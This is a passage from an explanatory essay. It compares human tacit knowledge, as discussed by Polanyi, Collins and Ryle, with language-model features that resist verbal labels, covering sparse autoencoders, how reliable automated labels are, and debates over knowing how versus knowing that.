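# Tacit expert knowledge as a model for machine skills that resist description

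## Network internals that resist verbal labels

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Chick sexers are a common example. They reliably sort newly hatched chicks into male and female but cannot fully explain how. Chess masters and radiologists have the same trouble with parts of their skill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge in the twentieth century. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which someone has already put into words, formulas or rules that another person can use.

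Artificial neural networks seem to present a similar problem. A language model can translate a letter or repair a computer program, and researchers can read every number it computes in the process, but nobody has found a good verbal description for many of those numbers. Whether the model is like an expert who cannot explain a skill depends on why the descriptions fail, and they fail for several different reasons.

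### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses arithmetic to produce more text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the input words and the output words. The model computes these lists in layers, each working on the results of the one before, and every token has its own list at every layer.

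A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number in the layer's list of activations. Trying to read a network by finding out what each neuron stands for usually works poorly, because many neurons are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses this term for neurons that fire in response to many different, unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, but predicting text requires tracking 10,000 different things. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out, the average neuron must then respond to more than one. The network can still tell the things apart if it represents each as a weighted combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The 10,000 directions cannot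 all be at right angles to each other, so activity along one slightly affects the readings along others. This interference matters less when only a few features are present at any one token, which seems to be normal in language.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a case from real language models in which several neurons respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the phrase is the only trigger they share. It stands out when their activations are added together, though no single neuron would identify it. The general theory rests on the miniature networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The paper's discussion presents superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, and the results on geometry and learning as much more uncertain.

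### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

If meanings lie along directions, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, it takes a list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ with $d$ entries and computes

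$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The middle list $\mathbf{z}$ has one entry per feature and far more entries than $\mathbf{h}$. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ towards $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping nearly all entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave $\mathbf{z}$ 64 times as many entries as $\mathbf{h}$ and let only 32 be nonzero at once. Each entry corresponds to a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the feature's direction.

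This procedure rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations from few parts, whether or not those parts are meaningful. Researchers hope the parts will be things a person would recognise.

### How a machine writes and tests a label

The features therefore have no names at first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a model names them by looking at the inputs where a direction is most active and noting what these have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this labeling in 2023 for single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Since one autoencoder can have millions of features, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues then built an open pipeline for automated interpretability, in which language models both write the labels and test them (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

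*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent version of the protocol. The researchers run a large body of text through the network and record where each feature is active. For a given feature, they collect up to ten passages with the strongest activity and a few more from each quarter of the activity range. A language model reads these passages and writes a one-sentence label describing what the feature is active on. A different language model then gets only the label and up to 100 new passages from separate articles. The feature is active on half of these passages, and the model predicts which ones. In a harder version of the test, the passages where the feature is inactive are ones where a similar feature is active.

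Three kinds of test are common. In detection, the judging model predicts whether a passage contains the feature. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens fit the label. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

Suppose a feature is active on passages about parcels arriving late, and a model has labelled it "problems with deliveries". A judge uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. It correctly identifies 45 of 50 active passages but wrongly flags 20 of 50 inactive ones because they mention broken or stolen parcels. Its accuracy is 0.90 on the active passages and 0.60 on the inactive ones. The detection score is the balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the two: (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75. Guessing would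 give 0.5, so the label scores well above chance even though it misses that the feature is specifically about lateness.

### How well the labels score

Real labels score in about that range. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. The errors run the opposite way from those in the parcel example. The judge's yes answers were right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the examples it should have. The labels were too narrow because the model wrote them from the strongest examples, while the test also included weak ones.

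*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text for a small model, Pythia-160M. The scale is slightly different, but 0.5 is again chance. The averages were steady, but the scores of individual features varied. When the researchers drew a new random sample of passages from the same text, the ten best-labelled features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. On this evidence, a single feature's score deserves very little trust.

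Some of the published scores have a worse problem. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their labels and test results. The site's software had cut most active passages so that activity peaked at the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and under a less favourable assumption about their positions, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880, which is no longer clearly ahead. Still, a stored score of 0.84 can't count as evidence for a label if a rule can match it without using the label. The labels do carry some information. On 49 features, with passages cut at random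 points, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features by hand, all from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the most strongly activating passages showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the sample therefore had both a visible pattern and a label that described it accurately. This is the most direct count among these studies, but it covers one autoencoder on one layer, and the share may be much higher elsewhere.

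*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) observes that many features can share one correct description, so even an accurate label may not identify which feature it describes.

### Four reasons a label can fail

A verbal label for a network feature can fail because the label is badly written, because the feature mixes several things, because the extraction method created the feature, or because no existing word fits. Only the last reason concerns the limits of language.

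Badly written labels are common, and the remedy is to write better ones. The 22 inaccurate labels in the Gemma sample are of this kind, since a person could see the pattern that the label got wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled "third-person singular verbs" but that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "belt" that was actually active on the expression "under someone's belt". Correcting these labels requires no new concepts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a model propose rival labels and test them with specially written prompts, which improved on labels written in one go. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced loose English with a small structured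 notation that was equally accurate and more consistent.

Some features mix unrelated things. Puri and colleagues describe one that is strongly active on the word "each" and also on many unrelated general words. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove such mixtures, but they do so only partly. *SAGE* (2025) criticizes single-pass labelling for missing features with several distinct patterns, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) suggests that features drawing on several subject areas may be harder to describe coherently. A mixed feature has no short label, but a list can still describe it, and Puri and colleagues count a description as good if it covers everything the feature encodes, related or not.

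Sometimes a feature reflects the autoencoder more than the network. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on identical data, but from different random starting points, learned different features. Chen encountered a cruder problem caused by a set-up error. Omitting the marker that normally opens a text made the activations at the first real token about 29 times as large as elsewhere, and this one position accounted for a median 84% of all feature activity. Anyone trying to name features from such data would be describing the error.

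Feature labels can score well even when a network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and in many settings the labels scored about as well as those for the trained originals. The features of the random networks tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to name. Heap and colleagues suspect that the structure was already in the text and that a random network preserves it. A good label therefore does not prove that a feature is part of a skill. It may also be possible to describe a skill in words even when a feature has no label.

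The remaining features are real, single and competently studied, but people have no word for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that there must be many such features, because machines divide up the world differently from people. Their best-known example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern lay behind it, which nobody has yet identified. They also cite work that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

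The paper argues for a position and assumes from the start that human and machine concepts differ, so it cannot prove that such features are common. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but they object that the description would be long and cumbersome, as it is for the Dutch *gezelligheid*. Their argument therefore supports the claim that some machine concepts lack a word, which is much weaker than the claim that no words could convey them.

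These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. The 155 Gemma features without a visible pattern could be mixtures, or artifacts of the autoencoder. Some could also be concepts that people lack, since a concept nobody has would look like a jumble to everyone. The count does not distinguish these possibilities, and neither does the finding by Puri and colleagues that labels fit less well when an autoencoder has 65,000 features than when it has 16,000. They suspect that finer features are harder to describe precisely, which could mean that the words don't exist or only that the labels need more careful wording.

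### Self-report and outside description

Every label discussed so far has come from an observer. An outside description is an account of a skill by a person or system that studies the possessor's behaviour or internals. A self-report is the possessor's own account of how it does the task. Feature labels are outside descriptions even though a language model writes them, because that model works from another model's activations, or from the passages that trigger them.

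Newer methods do not use a list of features, but they still rely on an observer to describe the network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in free English and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilding succeeds, the description must have contained the information needed to do it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions nevertheless make false claims about what the model had been reading, at a rate that does not fall with training.

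SAEVerbalizer sits closer to the border. Meng and colleagues inserted a feature's direction into a model's own activations and had the model complete the sentence "The target concept is:". That sounds like self-report. Before any training, though, the answers agreed with the reference labels for under 3% of features, and the researchers got the figure up to between 52% and 81%, depending on the test set, by training the model on 48,000 labels that came from outside observation. The model had largely learned to say what observers say. (Not entirely, perhaps: 1,500 labels were enough for 36% to 74%, on features it had never met, so some of the ability may have been there to begin with.)

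An observer may work out which cues a chick sexer uses even when the chick sexer can't say, and a model might in principle report something that no observer has managed to label. One method from 2026 picks out the J-space, a small part of a language model's activations that the model is ready to put into words. A feature can lie outside the J-space and still have a label. The familiar stories about experts describe failed self-report, whereas an unlabelled feature is a failure of outside description. It is therefore an open question whether experts who know more than they can tell are a good model for a real, single feature that careful observers still have no word for.

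## Tacit knowledge and the ways of being unable to tell

Michael Polanyi was a physical chemist who worked in Berlin and Manchester before he took a chair in social sciences in 1948. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003), he was arguing against the dominant view of his time, that science is free of values. Polanyi thought that scientists also rely on hunches and guesses that they can't always state in formal terms. He set out his account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell".

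People may be unable to tell what they know because they are keeping a secret, because they lack the words, or because the words they have don't help anyone. An unlabelled feature in a neural network is one that observers have failed to describe, and only some of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge are like that.

### Attending from the parts to the whole

Polanyi's opening example in *The Tacit Dimension* is recognizing a face. People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, or even a million, but usually can't say how. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts, he acknowledged that a witness could communicate a face using the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines for putting together a likeness. But he argued that the kit works only because the witness can match each drawn part against the remembered face, and the witness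 can't explain how they do this.

Polanyi's explanation is that people attend *from* some things *to* others. Someone who explores a dark cave with a stick at first feels the stick knocking against the palm. With practice, the knocks turn into a sense of the rock at the far end. The explorer still relies on the pressure against the hand but notices the rock. Polanyi called the awareness of the pressure subsidiary and the awareness of the rock focal. In the same way, people rely on the eyes, nose and mouth while they attend to the whole face.

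Telling is hard partly because people have to attend to the clues to describe them, and then they are no longer using them as clues. Polanyi's example is a pianist who falters when he starts to think about his fingers. But this shows only that describing a skill can disrupt it, not that no description exists, since the pianist could describe his playing after the concert from a film of his hands.

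### The bicycle rule

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi asked how cyclists stay upright. A rider who tips to one side turns the handlebars to that side, the bicycle starts to curve, and centrifugal force pushes the rider back up. Polanyi's exact rule is that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

In symbols, let $v$ be the speed, $r$ the radius of the curve, $\theta$ the tilt from the vertical and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity tips the rider further over with a strength of $g\tan\theta$, and the curve pushes back with a strength of $v^2/r$. The two balance when

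$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}.$$

A rider going 5 metres per second who tilts by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the same tilt needs a radius of about 7 metres. A tighter curve brings the rider back up.

Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and it wouldn't help them if they did. They cannot measure the angle, do the division in time to stay upright, or turn a radius into a push on the handlebars. Polanyi added that the rule leaves out other factors that matter in practice, so a rider who managed to follow it would still fall off. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already distinguished in the 1940s between knowing that something is true, such as this rule, and knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle.

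Still, the rule is correct, though incomplete, and Polanyi wrote it down. An engineer could build a fuller version into a machine that balances. So the bicycle is a poor, though common, example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from telling it.

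Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people relate to each other. They may be keeping a secret, assume that the listener already knows, or not realise that a detail matters. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of early laser builders who failed because they did not know that one lead had to be short. People can make any piece of relational knowledge explicit once they notice it, but Collins and Thorne point out that some always remains unsaid because scientists keep trying new things, which have unnoticed details of their own.

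Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and cycling is the standard example. Collins imagines riding on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would fall so slowly that a rider could work out the correction and apply it. On this view, the rule for balancing is useless on Earth because people are too slow to follow it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, which takes a sense of when a driver will give way and what a wave or a glance means. Both vary between countries. Collins and Thorne point out that a soldier can repeat the same movement every time and still be saluting, whereas a greeting has to change with the situation, and someone who repeats one mechanically may seem to be joking, hostile or mad. Collins thinks that scientists could in principle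 spell out somatic knowledge, but he sees no way to do the same for collective knowledge.

### Four things "cannot tell" can mean

People who say that experts cannot tell what they know may mean any of four things: the expert has not said it, the expert cannot say it, saying it does not give a learner the skill, or nobody could say it. Four ordinary cases show how much these claims differ.

| | Trade secret | Cycling | Recognising a face | Queue etiquette |
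|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person has not said it | True | Usually true | True | Partly true |
| The person cannot say it | False | True of most riders | True | False of the main rules |
| Saying it does not give a learner the skill | Mostly false | True | True | Partly true |
| Nobody could say it | False | False | Probably false | False of single cases, perhaps true of a complete list |

Collins counts deliberate concealment, such as a company hiding the recipe for a drink, as relational tacit knowledge. But the company could publish the recipe, and a competent chemist could then make the drink, so a trade secret doesn't qualify if tacit knowledge is what a person *cannot* fully state. Real recipes, however, tend to leave things out. The buyers of Henry Bessemer's patent for making steel sued him because they couldn't get the process to work, though he could.

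Cycling fits every claim about tacit knowledge except the claim that nobody could describe it. If cycling is the model for machine skills, an outsider may be able to find a short, correct description of a skill that nobody who has it can describe.

Queues are a harder case. Anyone can say that newcomers join at the back, but that rule doesn't settle what should happen when a man steps out to take a phone call and comes back, when a woman holds a place for a friend and six friends arrive, or when a second till opens and the people at the back get there first. People who grew up with queues judge such cases quickly and mostly agree. When asked about one, they can usually give a verdict and a reason, but nobody seems able to write a complete list of rules in advance. Collins's doubts about collective knowledge are convincing for the complete list but much less so for single judgements.

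### A formula for faces

When Polanyi wrote, recognising a face seemed a good example of a skill that nobody could describe. Chang and Tsao (2017) partly described it in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*. They recorded from single neurons in the face patches of macaques, small brain regions where many neurons respond selectively to faces.

They first turned faces into numbers. They took 200 photographs of faces from the front and marked 58 points by hand on each, such as points around the eyes and the outline. The positions of these points gave the shape of the face. They then warped each photograph so that its points sat in the average positions, which left the face's appearance, meaning its texture without its shape. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data varies most, and kept 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance.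 Each face became a list of 50 numbers, from which they could rebuild a close likeness of the original photograph.

Chang and Tsao then drew 2,000 artificial faces at random from this 50-dimensional space and showed them to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds at a time. Across the two animals they recorded 205 neurons. Each neuron's response followed a simple formula, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives as

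$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0.$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of numbers for the face, $\mathbf{c}$ is the neuron's list of weights, $c_0$ is a constant and $r$ is the response. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the response.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 on one dimension, 4 on another and 0 on all the rest. A face with the values 4 and 0 on those two dimensions adds 12 to the response, and so does a face with the values 0 and 3. The neuron responds equally to both faces, though they may look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao constructed very different faces on this principle and found that single neurons responded identically to them. A single neuron therefore does not pick out one person, because the identity of a face is spread over many neurons.

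The researchers could also run the formula backwards. They fitted it to 1,999 of the faces and used the neurons' responses to estimate the 50 numbers for the face they had left out. They then picked that face out of a set of 40 correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

Polanyi's example thus has at least a partial mathematical description, and most of the dimensions in that description have no everyday names. The first shape dimension changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together, a combination no witness would think to report. Some features in a language model may be nameless for the same reason.

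The difficulty of naming these dimensions, however, may come partly from the coordinates that Chang and Tsao chose, much as some features of a language model come from the autoencoder. Chang and Tsao derived their dimensions from photographs before recording any neurons, and a different method of analysis would have given different dimensions, some of which might have been easier to name. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports an experiment in which eyes, mouths, heads and bodies were swapped between pictures of macaques. The neurons responded mainly to single parts, which have ordinary names such as "eyes" and "mouth", and hardly at all to combinations.

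Researchers have also questioned how much the formula explains. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell even individual monkey faces apart, so their neurons may not show how people tell faces apart. They ask whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have given a different result, and they argue that researchers can decode faces from neurons that the brain does not use to recognise anyone. Polanyi was talking about familiar faces, but *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* reports that earlier researchers had tested the code only on unfamiliar ones.

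Newer work from Tsao's group complicates the formula. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and tracked the neurons' responses in 20-millisecond windows. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, a typical face neuron has weights suited to distinguishing faces from other objects. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the population switches to weights suited to distinguishing one face from another. In one of the two face patches they studied, 62% of the neurons clearly reversed their tuning along the main dimensions. A fixed list of weights for each neuron is therefore wrong, although a list that changes over time is still a description.

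The claim that nobody could say how faces are recognised looks much weaker than it did in 1966. The claims about the person still hold, because people can't report how they recognise a friend, and memorising 50 dimensions won't make them better at it. Face recognition has moved closer to cycling, where outsiders can use a formula that the person with the skill cannot.

### Whether anything is inexpressible in principle

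The philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), deny that any knowledge is inexpressible in principle. They agree that some skills have no general description that works for every reader. But a potter can say "press it like this" while pressing the clay, and a pupil who is watching can understand. Gascoigne and Thornton count that as putting the knowledge into words, even though the words depend on the demonstration. For them, tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can articulate only in context.

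Collins uses "tell" more strictly, for what people can pass on through marks or sounds alone. A transcript that reads "press it like this" is useless to someone who wasn't there. Much of this disagreement is about the word "tell", since both sides can accept that the pupil learns something and that the transcript doesn't help.

The two sides' substantive disagreement is about collective knowledge. Cycling and face recognition don't divide them, because Collins allows that science could spell out bodily skills, but queuing might. On Gascoigne and Thornton's account, a person who knows the etiquette can always point and say "not there, behind her", so the knowledge is expressible. Collins can reply that a newcomer who has heard this still doesn't know what to do in the next odd case. Both points seem right. A community can put each of its judgements into words without putting its *ability to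 judge* into words. Whether that makes the ability inexpressible depends on whether the judgements follow a pattern that an observer could work out, which nobody has shown either way.

Chuma and colleagues describe a similar split among management theorists. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi treated tacit knowledge as content that people can convert into metaphors, concepts and models. Haridimos Tsoukas objected that it isn't content to be converted. Chuma and colleagues suggest that each side is partly right, because some tacit knowledge can be put into words as soon as someone asks the right question, and some exists only as long as nobody spells it out. Their evidence for the second kind is a computer memory they designed. If they correct every storage error, they can trace each record exactly, but they lose a ranking of the records that emerges only when they tolerate errors. Even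 so, they can state the general law that produces the ranking. Their example shows that such a trade-off can exist in a machine, but it doesn't show that human skill works this way.

Polanyi also made the broader claim that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". Someone who reads a rule has to understand its words and see when it applies. Adding rules to explain this doesn't solve the problem, because the reader has to understand those too. This is a good argument against hoping to make everything explicit. But it applies to long division as much as to cycling, so it gives no reason to think that any particular skill or feature of a network is harder to describe than the rest.

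### The knowledge that language models are said to lack

Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack collective tacit knowledge, and their main example comes from physics. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of the recipients called it professionally done, but they all ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little, the journal and the paper mostly cited the same few people, and the paper looked like one more attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to each other in small, closed groups. A model that learns from text has no access to those conversations, and people discuss new ideas before anyone writes about them.

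Most of the reasons on Collins's list came from the physicists themselves, so they could put at least some of this knowledge into words. Collins and Thorne would answer that these reasons don't add up to a rule. Nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, and a filter that rejected every unknown author would also reject the next Einstein. The physicists know this, and they will give even a wild idea some attention if it comes from a colleague they respect. As with the queue, people can explain each decision but cannot write out a general rule for making them.

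Collins and Thorne also ran a test based on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host then opens a different box, reveals a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. In their version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. Collins and Thorne gave this version to 20 language models in April 2025, and all 20 recommended the swap. None mentioned that survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Collins and Thorne also collected 14 replies from people and discarded four as unsuitable. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was the better prize.

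The result is striking, but the test has several weaknesses. Collins and Thorne gave the models only the new question, but they first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people, who therefore had a reason to look for a twist. Two of the discarded replies were just a yes or no, and the people who sent them may never have thought about what a goat is worth. The models are also well over a year old. Most importantly, the missing knowledge was easy to state, since ten people stated it in a sentence or two. The test therefore shows that the models didn't mention something relevant, not that they lacked knowledge nobody can put into words.

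Collins and Thorne predict that models will pass once people have written about the puzzle, and they explain earlier improvements the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended swapping even when the boxes had glass doors. Later it got this right, presumably because people had discussed the mistake online. But Collins also tried a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats had left droppings on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so. If nobody had written about that version, the model must have carried something over from the cases it had seen, which counts against their claim that models fail as soon as a question is new.

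Some philosophers would say that language models can have tacit knowledge, but in a different sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge if it represents rules implicitly and those rules causally affect its behaviour. A model could meet that definition without having belonged to a group of physicists, so Budding's argument doesn't settle the question about collective knowledge.

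A better reply is that Collins and Thorne describe what models have had access to, not what they can learn. They largely concede this. They think a model may soon be able to sit in on experts' conversations and pick up understanding, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational wave physicists. They warn that the exposure would have to be structured, as it is for people, and that the model would still lack something because it would not have served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. But they say the same of Collins, so by their own account a well-informed human outsider has the same gap.

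## Knowing how and knowing that

Cyclists stay upright without knowing the rule for balancing, and learning the rule would not make them better riders. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that such cases show a general mistake about intelligence, in which philosophers either ignore knowing how to do things or try to reduce it to knowing that something is true.

In Gilbert Ryle's example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the opponent memorizes them all. The opponent may still play stupidly, because he doesn't notice that a maxim fits the position, or notices but can't see how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he could misapply that one too.

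### Ryle's regress

Ryle's target was the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule for doing it, and must consider that rule intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something a person does.
3. So the person must already have considered a further rule, about how to consider rules.
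4. The further rule needs another one, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so premise 1 is false.

The argument works against premise 1, but few of Ryle's later opponents accept it. These opponents, called intellectualists, believe that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth. That view leads to premise 1 only if people must consider a truth before they can use their knowledge of it, and critics reject this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a counterexample from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. She knows that this opens it, and she uses that knowledge without stopping to think about it. If people can use knowledge without first considering it, the regress doesn't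 start.

Ryle may not have been aiming at the wider view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowledge-that" in this argument to mean consulting recipes and other instructions.

Other philosophers have restarted the regress by asking how a person selects the right piece of knowledge. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot while reversing acts intelligently, even if she didn't decide to remember. People can be good or bad at remembering such things when they need them. If doing it well takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of another truth, then she must also bring *that* truth to bear at the right moment. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, replied that automatic mechanisms can do the selecting. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this reply cannot give intellectualists an adequate account of skilled action.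 The objection has some force, since the clever chess player differs from the stupid one largely in selecting the right maxim. If a mechanism selects it, it is odd to explain the difference by the truths the clever player knows.

Ryle has a similar problem, though. If using a truth requires a separate skill, he has to explain why using a skill doesn't require another one. Both sides have to accept that something in a skilled person responds to the situation without first consulting anything else. The regress argument doesn't settle whether that something is knowledge of a truth.

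### Knowing a way to do it

Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave the best-known intellectualist account in 2001. As *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarizes it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way $w$ of riding, that she could ride by doing $w$. She must also grasp this truth "under a practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A hotel guest may know that the alarm in room 12 is ringing without realising that it is the alarm in her own room. Both thoughts are about the same alarm, but only the thought about her own room gets her out of bed. Stanley and Williamson suggest that a person can likewise think about a way of riding a bicycle either practically or only as an observer.

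Their main argument comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a truth that answers the question of where she could find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows a truth that answers the question of how she could make it, and one recipe is enough to answer that question.

The argument works less well in other languages. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, *umet'*, which never introduces a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for knowing, but doesn't know how to play it, using *umet'*. Intellectualists answer that the ordinary verb here is about how people in general play the piano, while *umet'* is about John. That may be right, but grammar is at best indirect evidence about what goes on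 in a pianist.

A more direct objection is that knowing the relevant truth doesn't seem to be enough for knowing how. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson can reply that he knows this truth only as an observer, not in a "practical" way. Critics find the reply obscure, or suspect that "practical" just means that the person already knows how.

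Stanley later tried to solve the problem without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that the instructor's "could" means the beginner could swim that way after training, whereas a swimmer knows a way she can swim now. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argues that such modes can't solve the problem either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with a case that challenges Stanley's answer. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she may still drown if someone throws her into the pool.

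The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the practical mode less mysterious by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On her account, a person represents swimming practically if her representation breaks it down into instructions she can follow. The beginner at the poolside has no such representation. This answers the objection that the practical mode is obscure, but it also brings the account much closer to Ryle's. Having the representation now entails having the ability, because the instructions break down into basic operations that the swimmer performs without further instructions. Philosophers still disagree about whether the representation also counts as knowledge of a truth.

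Surgeons treating H.M. for epilepsy removed most of the brain structures he needed to form new memories of facts, leaving him with amnesia. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He can't have improved by remembering new facts about how to do it. Intellectualists point out that he couldn't begin a trial until someone told him again what the task was, so knowledge of facts played some part. Together, these observations suggest that the skill was partly knowledge of facts and partly something else.

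### Propositional and sayable

A proposition is what a statement expresses, the kind of thing that is true or false. Intellectualism holds that a skill consists in knowing propositions. Some critics object that skilled people often can't explain what they do, but this objection assumes that anyone who knows a proposition can state it.

Intellectualists reply that doing a thing and explaining it are different abilities, and that someone may have one without the other. Stanley adds that there is always *something* a skilled person can say. A boxer who can't describe his technique can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." Like the potter's "press it like this", the sentence is true but useless to anyone who isn't watching. It may also not capture the whole technique, because he acts out only part of it on any one occasion. Other intellectualists accept that practical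 ways of thinking may have no words, so a skill could be knowledge of a truth that the skilled person cannot state.

Ryle denied that a skill is knowledge of truths, but he thought it was always "possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person succeeds. For example, people argued validly before Aristotle, and logicians later extracted formulas from their arguments. Those formulas describe the skill correctly, although the people who had it never consulted them.

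So whether knowledge is propositional is a separate question from whether anyone can put it into words. Failure to describe something inside a neural network is not evidence that the network lacks knowledge of truths, and a good description would not show that it has such knowledge.

### States below the level of belief

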